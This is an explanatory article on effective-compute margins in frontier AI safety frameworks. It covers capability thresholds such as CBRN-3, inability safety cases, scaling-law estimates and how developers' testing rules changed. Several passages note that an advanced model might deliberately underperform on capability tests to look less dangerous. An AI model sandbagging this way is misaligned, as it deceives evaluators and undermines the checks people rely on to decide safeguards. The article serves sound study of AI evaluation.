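# Effective-compute margins as evidence that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities

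## Capability thresholds and arguments that a model is not dangerous

An effective-compute margin is a rule that some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used to decide when a new model needs full testing for dangerous capabilities. The developer compares the new model's effective compute with that of the last model it tested in full. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model, with better training methods counted as extra computation. If the new model's effective compute is less than a fixed multiple of the earlier model's (2x, 4x or 6x, depending on the company and the year), the new model can skip the full tests. Several companies have since dropped the number from their policies. It is still tempting to infer that a model only slightly ahead of a harmless one is probably harmless too, because the inference takes little effort.

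### Frameworks and thresholds

The rule comes from frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first framework that September. Anthropic's policy set capability levels, attached safeguards to each, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

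These frameworks were voluntary at first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how legislation increasingly requires them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use.

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The example throughout will be CBRN-3, an Anthropic threshold named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic reasoned that many more people could then do this kind of damage, and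 saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. A model at the threshold therefore needs a set of protections, called ASL-3, against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a near-identical threshold, now limited to chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

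Capability thresholds limit what a model can do, though what people care about is harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that it would be more principled to limit risk itself, such as by capping how much a model may raise the odds of a successful attack. But they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, while a developer can at least test what a model can do.

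A capability threshold has an effect only if someone has to establish which side of it a model is on. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements that a moderately resourced group could add later. Otherwise, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3 because the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

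In February 2026 Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach a different threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that confidently ruling out this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### The inability argument

An argument that a model sits below a capability threshold is a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have long used safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to argue that an AI system will not do some harmful thing. An inability argument holds that the system cannot do it, even with every safeguard removed, a control argument holds that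 safeguards will stop it, and a trustworthiness argument holds that the system could do it but would not. The template uses an inability argument because that type is the simplest and best understood. Developers at the time also relied heavily on inability arguments, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls the core of safety cases up to that point.

The usual evidence that a model is not dangerous is that it fails a set of tests. Developers test with proxy tasks because it would be irresponsible to let people try to build a bioweapon with the model's help. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a process in which a team of testers first lists the ways that people, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe. For each one, the team designs a safer proxy task, chosen so that a model unable to do the task would also be unable to carry out the real plan. The testers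 then try hard to get the model to succeed. If it still fails, and will continue to fail for as long as it is in use, the developer can conclude that the model lacks the capabilities those plans require.

Goemans and colleagues use the example of a model that might let a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. As a proxy for this ability, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system. The developer measures performance in several set-ups, which can include non-experts working with the model's help, and compares it with that of apprentices. A result below the apprentice level supports the claim that the model lacks this capability, but only if the puzzles resemble real attacks and the testers have thought of the easiest routes to harm.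 Goemans and colleagues state these assumptions as separate claims that need their own support.

A single success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure may mean either that the capability is missing or that the testers used a poor prompt. *Safety Cases* adds that more advanced systems might deliberately perform below their ability. Drawing out a model's full ability during a test is called elicitation, and a negative result is about as reliable as the elicitation behind it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse harmful requests, and to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could bring. *Safety Cases* also recommends that testers do the proxy task themselves and train the model on their demonstrations. Failure after this training is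 stronger evidence that the capability is missing, but it is not conclusive, because the demonstrations may be too few or the model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated.

The argument also requires that the model keep failing at the dangerous task after its release, even as people find better ways to use it. *Safety Cases* proposes that developers show a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the model fails much easier versions of the task. It also suggests that they forecast capabilities by extrapolating from training compute, which is close to the idea behind effective-compute margins.

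Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. *Safety Cases* rates them strong as evidence but weak in scalability, arguing that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. Anthropic may already be unable to rely on such arguments for the CBRN-3 type of threshold, since under its July 2026 policy it plans simply to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

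### Why full testing is slow

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main kinds of misuse test: automated assessments, probing by experts, and human uplift trials. Automated assessments are the easiest to repeat, but they capture little of the back-and-forth through which a person would misuse a model. Uplift trials address the question in the CBRN-3 threshold more directly, because they measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

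Trials with human participants are also the most laborious evaluations. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for at least three arms in every trial (people alone, the model alone, and people with the model) and enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Large trials like this can take months to plan, run and analyse. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that evaluation could stall if developers had to repeat them too often during development.

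Elicitation takes money as well as time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of one Anthropic experiment, on building a C compiler, at about $20,000, and that of a smaller experiment, on making an iPhone app, at about $1,000. Neither tested for dangerous capabilities, but the figures give a rough idea of what it costs to elicit a model's best performance on a single long task.

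Companies have a safety reason to test less often, besides the obvious commercial one, because a hurried test is more likely to miss a dangerous capability and so clear a model that has it. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months. In an October 2024 review of that policy, the company reported that its latest round had finished three days late, while staff improved their elicitation, and that some tests had still lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a full assessment, including the decision that followed, would ideally take about a month.

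Developers change their models far more often than they can run a programme like that, so they needed an inexpensive way to tell which changes required a new round. In a proposal from outside the companies, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a statistical model to predict uplift from ordinary benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. The margin rule similarly uses compute to decide when a new round is needed.

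### Training compute and the margin rule

Developers make a large AI model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data and learns general patterns from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is everything done to improve the model afterwards. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In discussions of dangerous capabilities, the term also covers better prompting and software tools attached to the finished model, because these also change what people can get it to do.

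Raw training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. It is attractive as a yardstick because developers can count it, and can estimate it before a run begins. It also bears a regular relation to one measure of how good a model is. During pretraining, developers track the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts its data, so lower is better. As compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the standard form for a model whose size and data make the best use of a given compute budget:

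$$L - \epsilon \propto c^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $c$ is the compute, $\epsilon$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $\alpha$ is a constant that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, four times the compute would shrink the gap between the loss and its floor by about 7 percent. Researchers call relationships like this scaling laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have held across models differing in size by a factor of a million, though they are observed patterns and could break down beyond the range people have tried. They also describe a model's average score at prediction, which does not directly show what the model can do.

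Effective compute is meant to account for improvements in method that raw compute leaves out. If a developer has fully tested model A and cleared it, and then trains model B with 3x the effective compute of A, B does not need full testing under a 4x margin rule. Model A remains the baseline until the developer fully tests another model. A third model with 1.5x the effective compute of B would have 4.5x that of A, so it would need full testing even though it is only a small step up from B.

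### Screen or evidence

A developer can use this rule in two ways, which have very different requirements. The first is as a screen to decide which models should get a month of testing. A screen can be crude, as long as it picks out most of the models worth a closer look. If it sometimes selects a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time.

An effective-compute margin can also serve as evidence that model B lacks a dangerous capability. The argument is that model A lacked the capability and B has only 3x A's effective compute, so B lacks it too. This uses the margin in place of test results for B, which do not exist. The argument works only if A really lacked the capability, and by enough that a 3x increase would not be sufficient to gain it. The effective-compute figure must also reflect all changes between A and B that affect the capability, including changes in post-training.

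Koessler and colleagues make a similar distinction for raw training compute. They favour using compute thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve scrutiny, but oppose using them to define when a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is such an imperfect proxy for risk. They were discussing fixed limits, such as the $10^{25}$ operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk. An effective-compute margin is a better proxy, since it accounts for improved methods and starts from a model that someone has tested. Their objection is therefore somewhat weaker against such margins, though a measure good enough to identify models for scrutiny may still be too weak to justify a release.

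Most margin rules look like screens for deciding which models need full testing, but a screen can also serve as evidence that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic called its 4x comparison a "preliminary assessment", and a senior official could order full testing whatever the result. Otherwise, a model under both the 4x margin and a separate limit on accumulated post-training improvements needed no further testing, and the company could go on to release it. Any claim that such a model was below the CBRN-3 threshold then had to rest on the baseline model's test results and the size of the gap between the two models.

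## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match a model's performance. Suppose a developer trains a new model with a better method but the same raw training compute (number of operations) as its last model, and the new model reaches a lower loss. If the old method would have needed three times as many operations to reach that loss, the new model has 3x the effective compute of the old one.

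The idea of effective compute is older than the safety frameworks that use it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) cites Hernandez and Brown's 2020 finding that newer methods could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Such research measures a whole field's progress over many years. A safety framework needs a much finer measure because it compares two particular models and must distinguish a 3x difference from a 4x or 6x one.

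### Three published definitions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. The company proposed to measure it by tracking how capabilities grow with scale, for example through cross-entropy loss on a test set. Cross-entropy loss is the standard prediction score that developers track during pretraining. The definition gives no baseline year for judging which techniques are improvements. It also covers improvements to fine-tuning, which loss on ordinary text measures poorly because fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

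Version 2.2, from May 2025, settled the first point by making the baseline model the reference. A new model has a K-fold increase in effective compute if, after pretraining, it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets related to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. The measure therefore excluded post-training, which the policy limited by calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for it. Anthropic called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

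The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) describes effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one metric. All four are inputs to training. The definition could describe a number calculated from those inputs or one derived from test results, and Google does not specify which.

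A better pretraining algorithm raises effective compute under all three definitions, but the definitions can give different values for the same model. If a developer spends half a year fine-tuning its baseline model and does no new pretraining, the model's effective compute rises under Anthropic's 2023 definition but stays at 1x under the 2025 one.

### Reading effective compute off a scaling curve

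The measurement starts from the scaling law for loss. Call the gap between a model's loss and its floor the reducible loss, $R$. For a fixed training method,

$$R = A\,C^{-a}$$

where $C$ is training compute and $A$ and $a$ are constants. A developer first fits this curve to a series of models that it has trained with the reference method. It then measures the new model's loss, subtracts the floor, and solves for the compute at which the reference method would have done equally well:

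$$C_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{A}{R_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/a}$$

Dividing by the same expression for the baseline model removes $A$ and leaves the multiple that a framework compares with its margin:

$$K = \left(\frac{R_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/a}$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early value for the exponent, finding $a$ to be about 0.05 in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With that value, as in the earlier example, a 2x increase lowers reducible loss by 3.4 percent, a 4x increase by 6.7 percent and a 6x increase by 8.6 percent. The reductions for 4x and 6x therefore differ by only about two percentage points.

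Because $1/a$ is 20, small errors in the loss become large errors in the estimate. Measuring the reducible loss 1 percent too high makes the estimate 18 percent too low, and measuring it 1 percent too low makes the estimate 22 percent too high. A model whose true value is 4x could therefore get an estimate of 3.3x or 4.9x.

### What later scaling fits change

Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a floor. Their curve heads towards zero loss, although they noted that real performance must flatten out before then. Later work put the floor in. The most influential example is the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

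$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) in the training data, and $E$ is the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the same equation to 240 of those models. If a developer divides its compute between size and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. That works out at about 0.15 for the original fit and 0.18 for the refit, three times the 2020 value or more.

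| Fit | Exponent $a$ | Fall in reducible loss at 4x | Fall in total loss at 4x | Effect of a 1% error in total loss on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.05 | 6.7% | 6.7% | about 20% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.15 | 19% | 1.5% | a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.18 | 22% | 1.1% | a factor of 2.8 to 3.5 |

For the two later fits, the last two columns assume a baseline of $10^{25}$ operations, which is a long extrapolation from the models in the data. With the steeper exponent, a 1 percent error in reducible loss changes the estimate by only 6 or 7 percent. But developers can directly observe only total loss, and on these curves the floor makes up 92 to 95 percent of it at that scale. A 1 percent error in total loss is therefore a 13 to 20 percent error in reducible loss, enough to change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

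With a large enough test set, a developer can measure total loss to well within 1 percent. The floor is harder to pin down because it is a guess at what the loss would be with unlimited compute. The original fit put it at 1.69 and the refit at 1.82, a difference about as large as the whole reducible loss at $10^{25}$ operations. The other constants partly offset this difference, since both curves pass close to the same measurements. But if a new model's total loss is 0.021 lower than that of a baseline trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the refit puts its effective compute at 4x the baseline's, and the original fit puts it at about 2.7x.

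The later fits also explain why Google's framework roughly equates a 6x increase in effective compute with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so 6x the compute means a model about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4, times as large. The 2020 paper recommended putting most extra compute into size, which would have made the model 3.7 times as large.

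The exponents also depend on how researchers count parameters and compute, and on how they train their models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews two attempts to explain why the 2020 and 2022 results differ. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to the 2020 paper leaving some parameters out of its count. Porian and colleagues point to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser. The 2025 paper itself finds the Chinchilla advice on dividing compute robust, but that advice can be good even if the estimate of the floor is poor.

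Extrapolation makes all of this worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and searched for every curve that fitted them at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. At 300 times the compute of the largest model in each set, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best possible fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1 percent of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. A developer that fits its reference curve to small models and extrapolates to a frontier model could make errors of this kind. It can reduce them by training reference models close to the baseline in size, but this costs much more. Even then, it should treat the curve as a local description,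 since the slope can differ from one range of scale to another (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

### Estimates from inputs and from performance

Everything so far has been a performance-based estimate, because it starts from the new model's measured loss. An input-based estimate starts from what went into training:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times m$$

Here $C$ is raw training compute. The efficiency factor $m$ is the developer's estimate of how many times more compute the reference method needs than the developer's current method.

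Ho and colleagues use a version of this. They multiply a model's parameters and data by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date, then calculate effective compute from the results. This suits their purpose of estimating the average rate of progress. It would be a crude way to compare two models, because it assigns every model from 2023 the average improvement for that year, whether or not the developer used the better methods.

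Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also contains an input-based estimate, in a separate footnote from its definition of effective compute. The company needed a figure for normal progress to set a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It multiplied yearly growth of 4.2x in raw compute, 2.8x in algorithmic efficiency and 3x in post-training (its own informal estimate) to get about 35x a year. The policy's definition leaves out post-training, and including it could matter for the 4x margin. At 3x a year, six months of post-training progress would multiply effective compute by about 1.7, taking a model from 3x after pretraining to about 5.2x.

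The input-based method has a clear advantage for safety because its estimate does not depend on how the new model behaves. A model that deliberately performs badly or a tester who uses a poor prompt cannot lower it. Like raw compute, the estimate is also available before training begins, when plans are still easy to change.

The weak point of the estimate is the efficiency factor, which the developer usually has to find by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The estimate therefore still depends on performance, but that of smaller models, and the saving may be different at full scale. Ho and colleagues calculate that following the Chinchilla advice instead of the 2020 advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four, depending on the size of the model. If a new model used the same raw compute as the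 old one, a 2x saving would leave it well inside a 4x margin, while a 4x saving would put it at the limit.

A performance-based estimate needs no such factor. If the developer improves the architecture, the data or the optimiser, the loss falls and the estimate rises, even if nobody knows which change was responsible. But the estimate then relies on testing the model's behaviour, so it has the problems of any behavioural test. For example, if some of the test text has leaked into the training data, the loss will be lower than the model's real ability justifies. The model could also, in principle, underperform deliberately. This seems unlikely while the model is still in pretraining and the test only measures how well it predicts text, but it is more of a concern when the developer scores a finished model on benchmarks.

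If the margin rule relies on a performance-based estimate, the developer still has to test the new model, but with a quick test of something else instead of a slow test of dangerous capabilities. A careful developer could calculate both kinds of estimate and act on the higher one, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

### The choice of data and reference curve

A performance-based estimate also depends on which performance the developer measures. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) show this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using a measure very close to effective compute. They took benchmark scores for 77 publicly available models from 21 families (sets of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes). Within each family, general capability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the line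 differed between families. To compare models across families, they calculated how much compute a reference family, Meta's Llama 2, would need to match a given model on a given task. They could then express any model's ability in "Llama-2 FLOPs", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

The calculation gives a different number for each task, because each task draws on a different mix of skills. When Ruan and colleagues predicted how well models would do as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, they gave programming skill a large weight. A model trained mostly on code would have more Llama-2 FLOPs on agent tasks than on a test of general knowledge. Similarly, under Anthropic's plan for a weighted mix of coding and science datasets, the effective compute of a new model that improved mainly in biology would depend on how much of the mix was biology. For a threshold like CBRN-3, a developer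 would want that share to be large, but a narrow dataset also makes the measurement noisier.

How a developer splits text into tokens (tokenisation) also affects the measurement. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their scaling laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenisation. If the new model uses longer tokens than the baseline, each token is harder to predict, so the model's loss per token is higher even if it understands the text equally well. Developers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but only if they know the correction is needed.

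To check a claim that a model was at, say, 3x, an outsider would need both models' losses on the same text, the text itself and any weighting applied to it, and a reference curve for the baseline's training method. Companies rarely publish any of these. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy names coding and science as examples but does not specify the datasets or their weighting. An input-based estimate would also be difficult, since Ruan and colleagues had no compute figures for proprietary models such as GPT-4.

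The history of the Chinchilla fit suggests that outside checks are useful. Without the original data, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of it from a published chart, using the colour of each dot to work out that model's loss. They found that the published equation fitted the data badly and that its stated uncertainty was far too small. Intervals that narrow would have required around 600,000 training runs. The original team then confirmed the cause, a setting that had made their fitting program stop too early. The error lasted about two years in one of the field's best-known scaling laws. Outsiders could find it only because the paper had printed its results in a chart, whereas a company's internal reference curve gets no outside check of this kind.

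### Capability scales

Since 2025, researchers have tried to use public benchmark scores to place all models on one scale of general capability. The best known of these scales is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. If such a scale could substitute for effective compute, outsiders could check a developer's margin themselves.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and they assume that

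$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The program then finds the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided other models link those tests together. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

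These values have no natural unit. An index score on its own is an abstract number, in Epoch AI's words, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the index as harder to interpret than a scale tied to some outside quantity. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar scale and notes that its origin and unit are arbitrary too. That alone would not stop a developer from using such a scale to measure a margin, because it can convert a gap in capability into a multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues find that within a model family

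$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute. A gap of $\Delta C$ between two models then corresponds to a multiple of $e^{\Delta C/k}$, and any change of unit cancels out.

The slope $k$ is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate it for only three model families and got 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They distrusted the last value but had no strong reason to exclude it. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-4o at 1.77. With the Llama 2 slope, GPT-4o has about 2.3 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and with the Llama 3.1 slope it has about 4.1 times. Under a 4x rule, GPT-4o would therefore need full testing only with the Llama 3.1 slope. More data on small models would help settle the slope, but Epoch AI prioritizes the most advanced models and has patchier coverage of smaller ones, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities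 Index (ECI)*.

The scores are also uncertain. A 4x difference in effective compute is roughly six points on the published index, converting at the average slope. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is about three points wide for OpenAI's o1 and o3 models and five for o1-mini. The scores are therefore precise enough to show that one model is well ahead of another, but not to reliably separate 3x from 4x, or 4x from 6x.

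Other data support the index as a ranking. *Messier* (2026) built a separate scale from its own collection of agent test results and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch AI's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. But a rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between models, and a margin is a claim about the size of a gap. METR's time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete, provide evidence about gap size. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. On their formula, a 4x difference in effective compute at the average slope corresponds to tasks about 2.4 times as long.

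A benchmark scale also measures more than Anthropic's pretraining metric does, because benchmark scores reflect post-training and the compute a model spends reasoning. According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Including post-training and reasoning is an advantage for safety, since people who misuse a model will use the finished version. But a 4x gap on the index is a different quantity from a 4x gap in pretraining loss, so a developer that switched from one to the other would need to choose a new margin.

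A single score can also hide progress in one field. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on a benchmark that used images. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, but a developer concerned with CBRN-3 would need one for biology and chemistry.

Anthropic has begun to use the index internally for a different purpose, which is to look for signs that progress is speeding up. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's test results, tracks Anthropic models' scores on the index over time. The company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic fits two straight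 lines to the scores over time and checks whether the later one is steeper. The index's arbitrary unit doesn't affect this check, because it cancels when the company divides one slope by the other. The check also needs no reference family, because it doesn't convert scores into compute.

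## The rules in company frameworks and how they have changed

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three leading developers each wrote a multiple of effective compute into a safety framework. Anthropic used 4x, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used 2x, and Google used 6x. None explained why it chose its number. Google dropped the number from its framework in February 2025, OpenAI from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that April, and Anthropic from its policy in February 2026.

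| Framework | Date | When a model needs testing or assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | After every 4x increase, and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | As often as needed, including after any increase above 2x or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Every 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (as an aim) |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At 4x or more, or after six months of post-training improvements |
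| Google, version 2.0 | February 2025 | "Regularly", for the most powerful models |
| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Before any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
| Google, version 3.0 | September 2025 | Before a new frontier model's first release, and again after a material increase in performance |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | In a risk report every 3 to 6 months |
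| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | As in 3.0, but again only if the increase could also undermine the case that the risk is acceptable |

Company frameworks have used multiples of effective compute in three ways. The earliest frameworks used them to set how often a company should test. The second version of Anthropic's policy let the company skip testing a model that fell below 4x. It also used a multiple of 1x to compare new models with one that already needed stronger safeguards.

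### Testing at intervals

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. This promise is hard to keep because a model becomes more capable during training, while testing a partly trained model is slow and usually requires fine-tuning it first. The model may already have crossed the threshold by the time the results are available.

Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a capability level somewhat below the one it was worried about, aiming for a safety buffer of 6x effective compute between the two. It also promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Because this interval was smaller than the buffer, training could continue during testing. A separate round of tests every three months would catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

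If an alarm came before the safeguards were ready, the policy also required Anthropic to pause training and investigate. Anthropic could replace tests that turned out to be too cautious, but it had to update the policy first and do both before resuming training. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company had to lock down access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and revise the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often. Anthropic expected that higher levels of risk might call for testing at every 2x increase in effective compute, or for a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training. It therefore treated 4x as a provisional figure for the models of 2023.

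This version did not exempt any model from testing, but in practice the company could train a model to 3x the effective compute of the last one it had tested and release it before the next quarterly round. Nobody would have tested that model for dangerous capabilities, and the buffer would be the only evidence that it was below the threshold.

In its rule, published three months later, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This included any increase in effective compute above 2x and any "major algorithmic breakthrough". The rule is usually shortened to "every 2x", but OpenAI also had to test a model with a 1.5x increase if it had reason to think the model had gained a significant new ability.

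OpenAI may have mentioned algorithmic breakthroughs to cover advances that a measurement of pretraining would miss. Otherwise the mention would seem redundant, since effective compute is supposed to count better algorithms already. The beta does not define effective compute, so its scope is unclear, but one of its invented scenarios fits this reading. OpenAI's testers discover a much more effective way to prompt a model, which requires no extra training compute. They update their forecasts and find that the next model will probably reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months, so they ask for an urgent review.

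OpenAI's public summary left most of this out. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes it as promising evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", with no mention of breakthroughs. The post also warns that a company can meet safety requirements as a box-ticking exercise and lose their value. This would be easier to do with the summary's version of the rule than with the full clause, because a company can check a number without asking whether anything important has changed.

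Google made a weaker commitment. It was "aiming to evaluate" its models for every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early warning evaluations that a model would pass before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold. Google's buffer was therefore the same size as its interval, while Anthropic's buffer was larger than its interval.

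Google may never have applied its 6x rule as written. The company said in May 2024 that it aimed to implement the framework by early 2025, and it published a new version without the 6x figure on 4 February 2025.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, also used a factor of six in its 2024 framework. It planned to test its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, and suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator. A sixfold increase in performance has no clear meaning on its own, and effective compute is one of the few ways to define it.

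### Exemption from testing

Anthropic turned its interval into an exemption in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. The wording here comes from version 2.2, of May 2025. In its preliminary assessment, Anthropic would ask whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model counted as notably more capable if it met either of two conditions:

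- It performed notably better on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, which the policy defined as an increase of 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither applied, "no further testing is necessary", unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided otherwise.

This is a much stronger use of the number than in version 1.0, where it set when a company's next test was due. Under the exemption, a company can use it to justify not testing a particular model, possibly one about to go on sale. The first condition softens this a little, since a company that followed it closely would at least have automated test results in relevant areas.

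The six-month limit is measured in calendar time, which can produce odd results. A model with 3.9x the baseline's effective compute would be exempt two months after the baseline's assessment, while a model with 1.1x would need full testing in the seventh month. The limit also doesn't adjust for the pace of post-training improvements, so a model would still be exempt if the company had made a year's normal progress in four months.

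Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a comprehensive assessment had to include a forecast of how far additional training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round. Skipping a test was a risk judgement that depended on these forecasts. But the policy described them as informal, and Anthropic said it would try to improve them "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet that reliable.

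Another footnote said that if a baseline model fell just short of a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than "the default 4x" until the ASL-3 protections were in place. Anthropic thus conceded that 4x was not safe for every baseline. However, the policy left the adjustment to the officer's discretion and gave no method for calculating a smaller margin.

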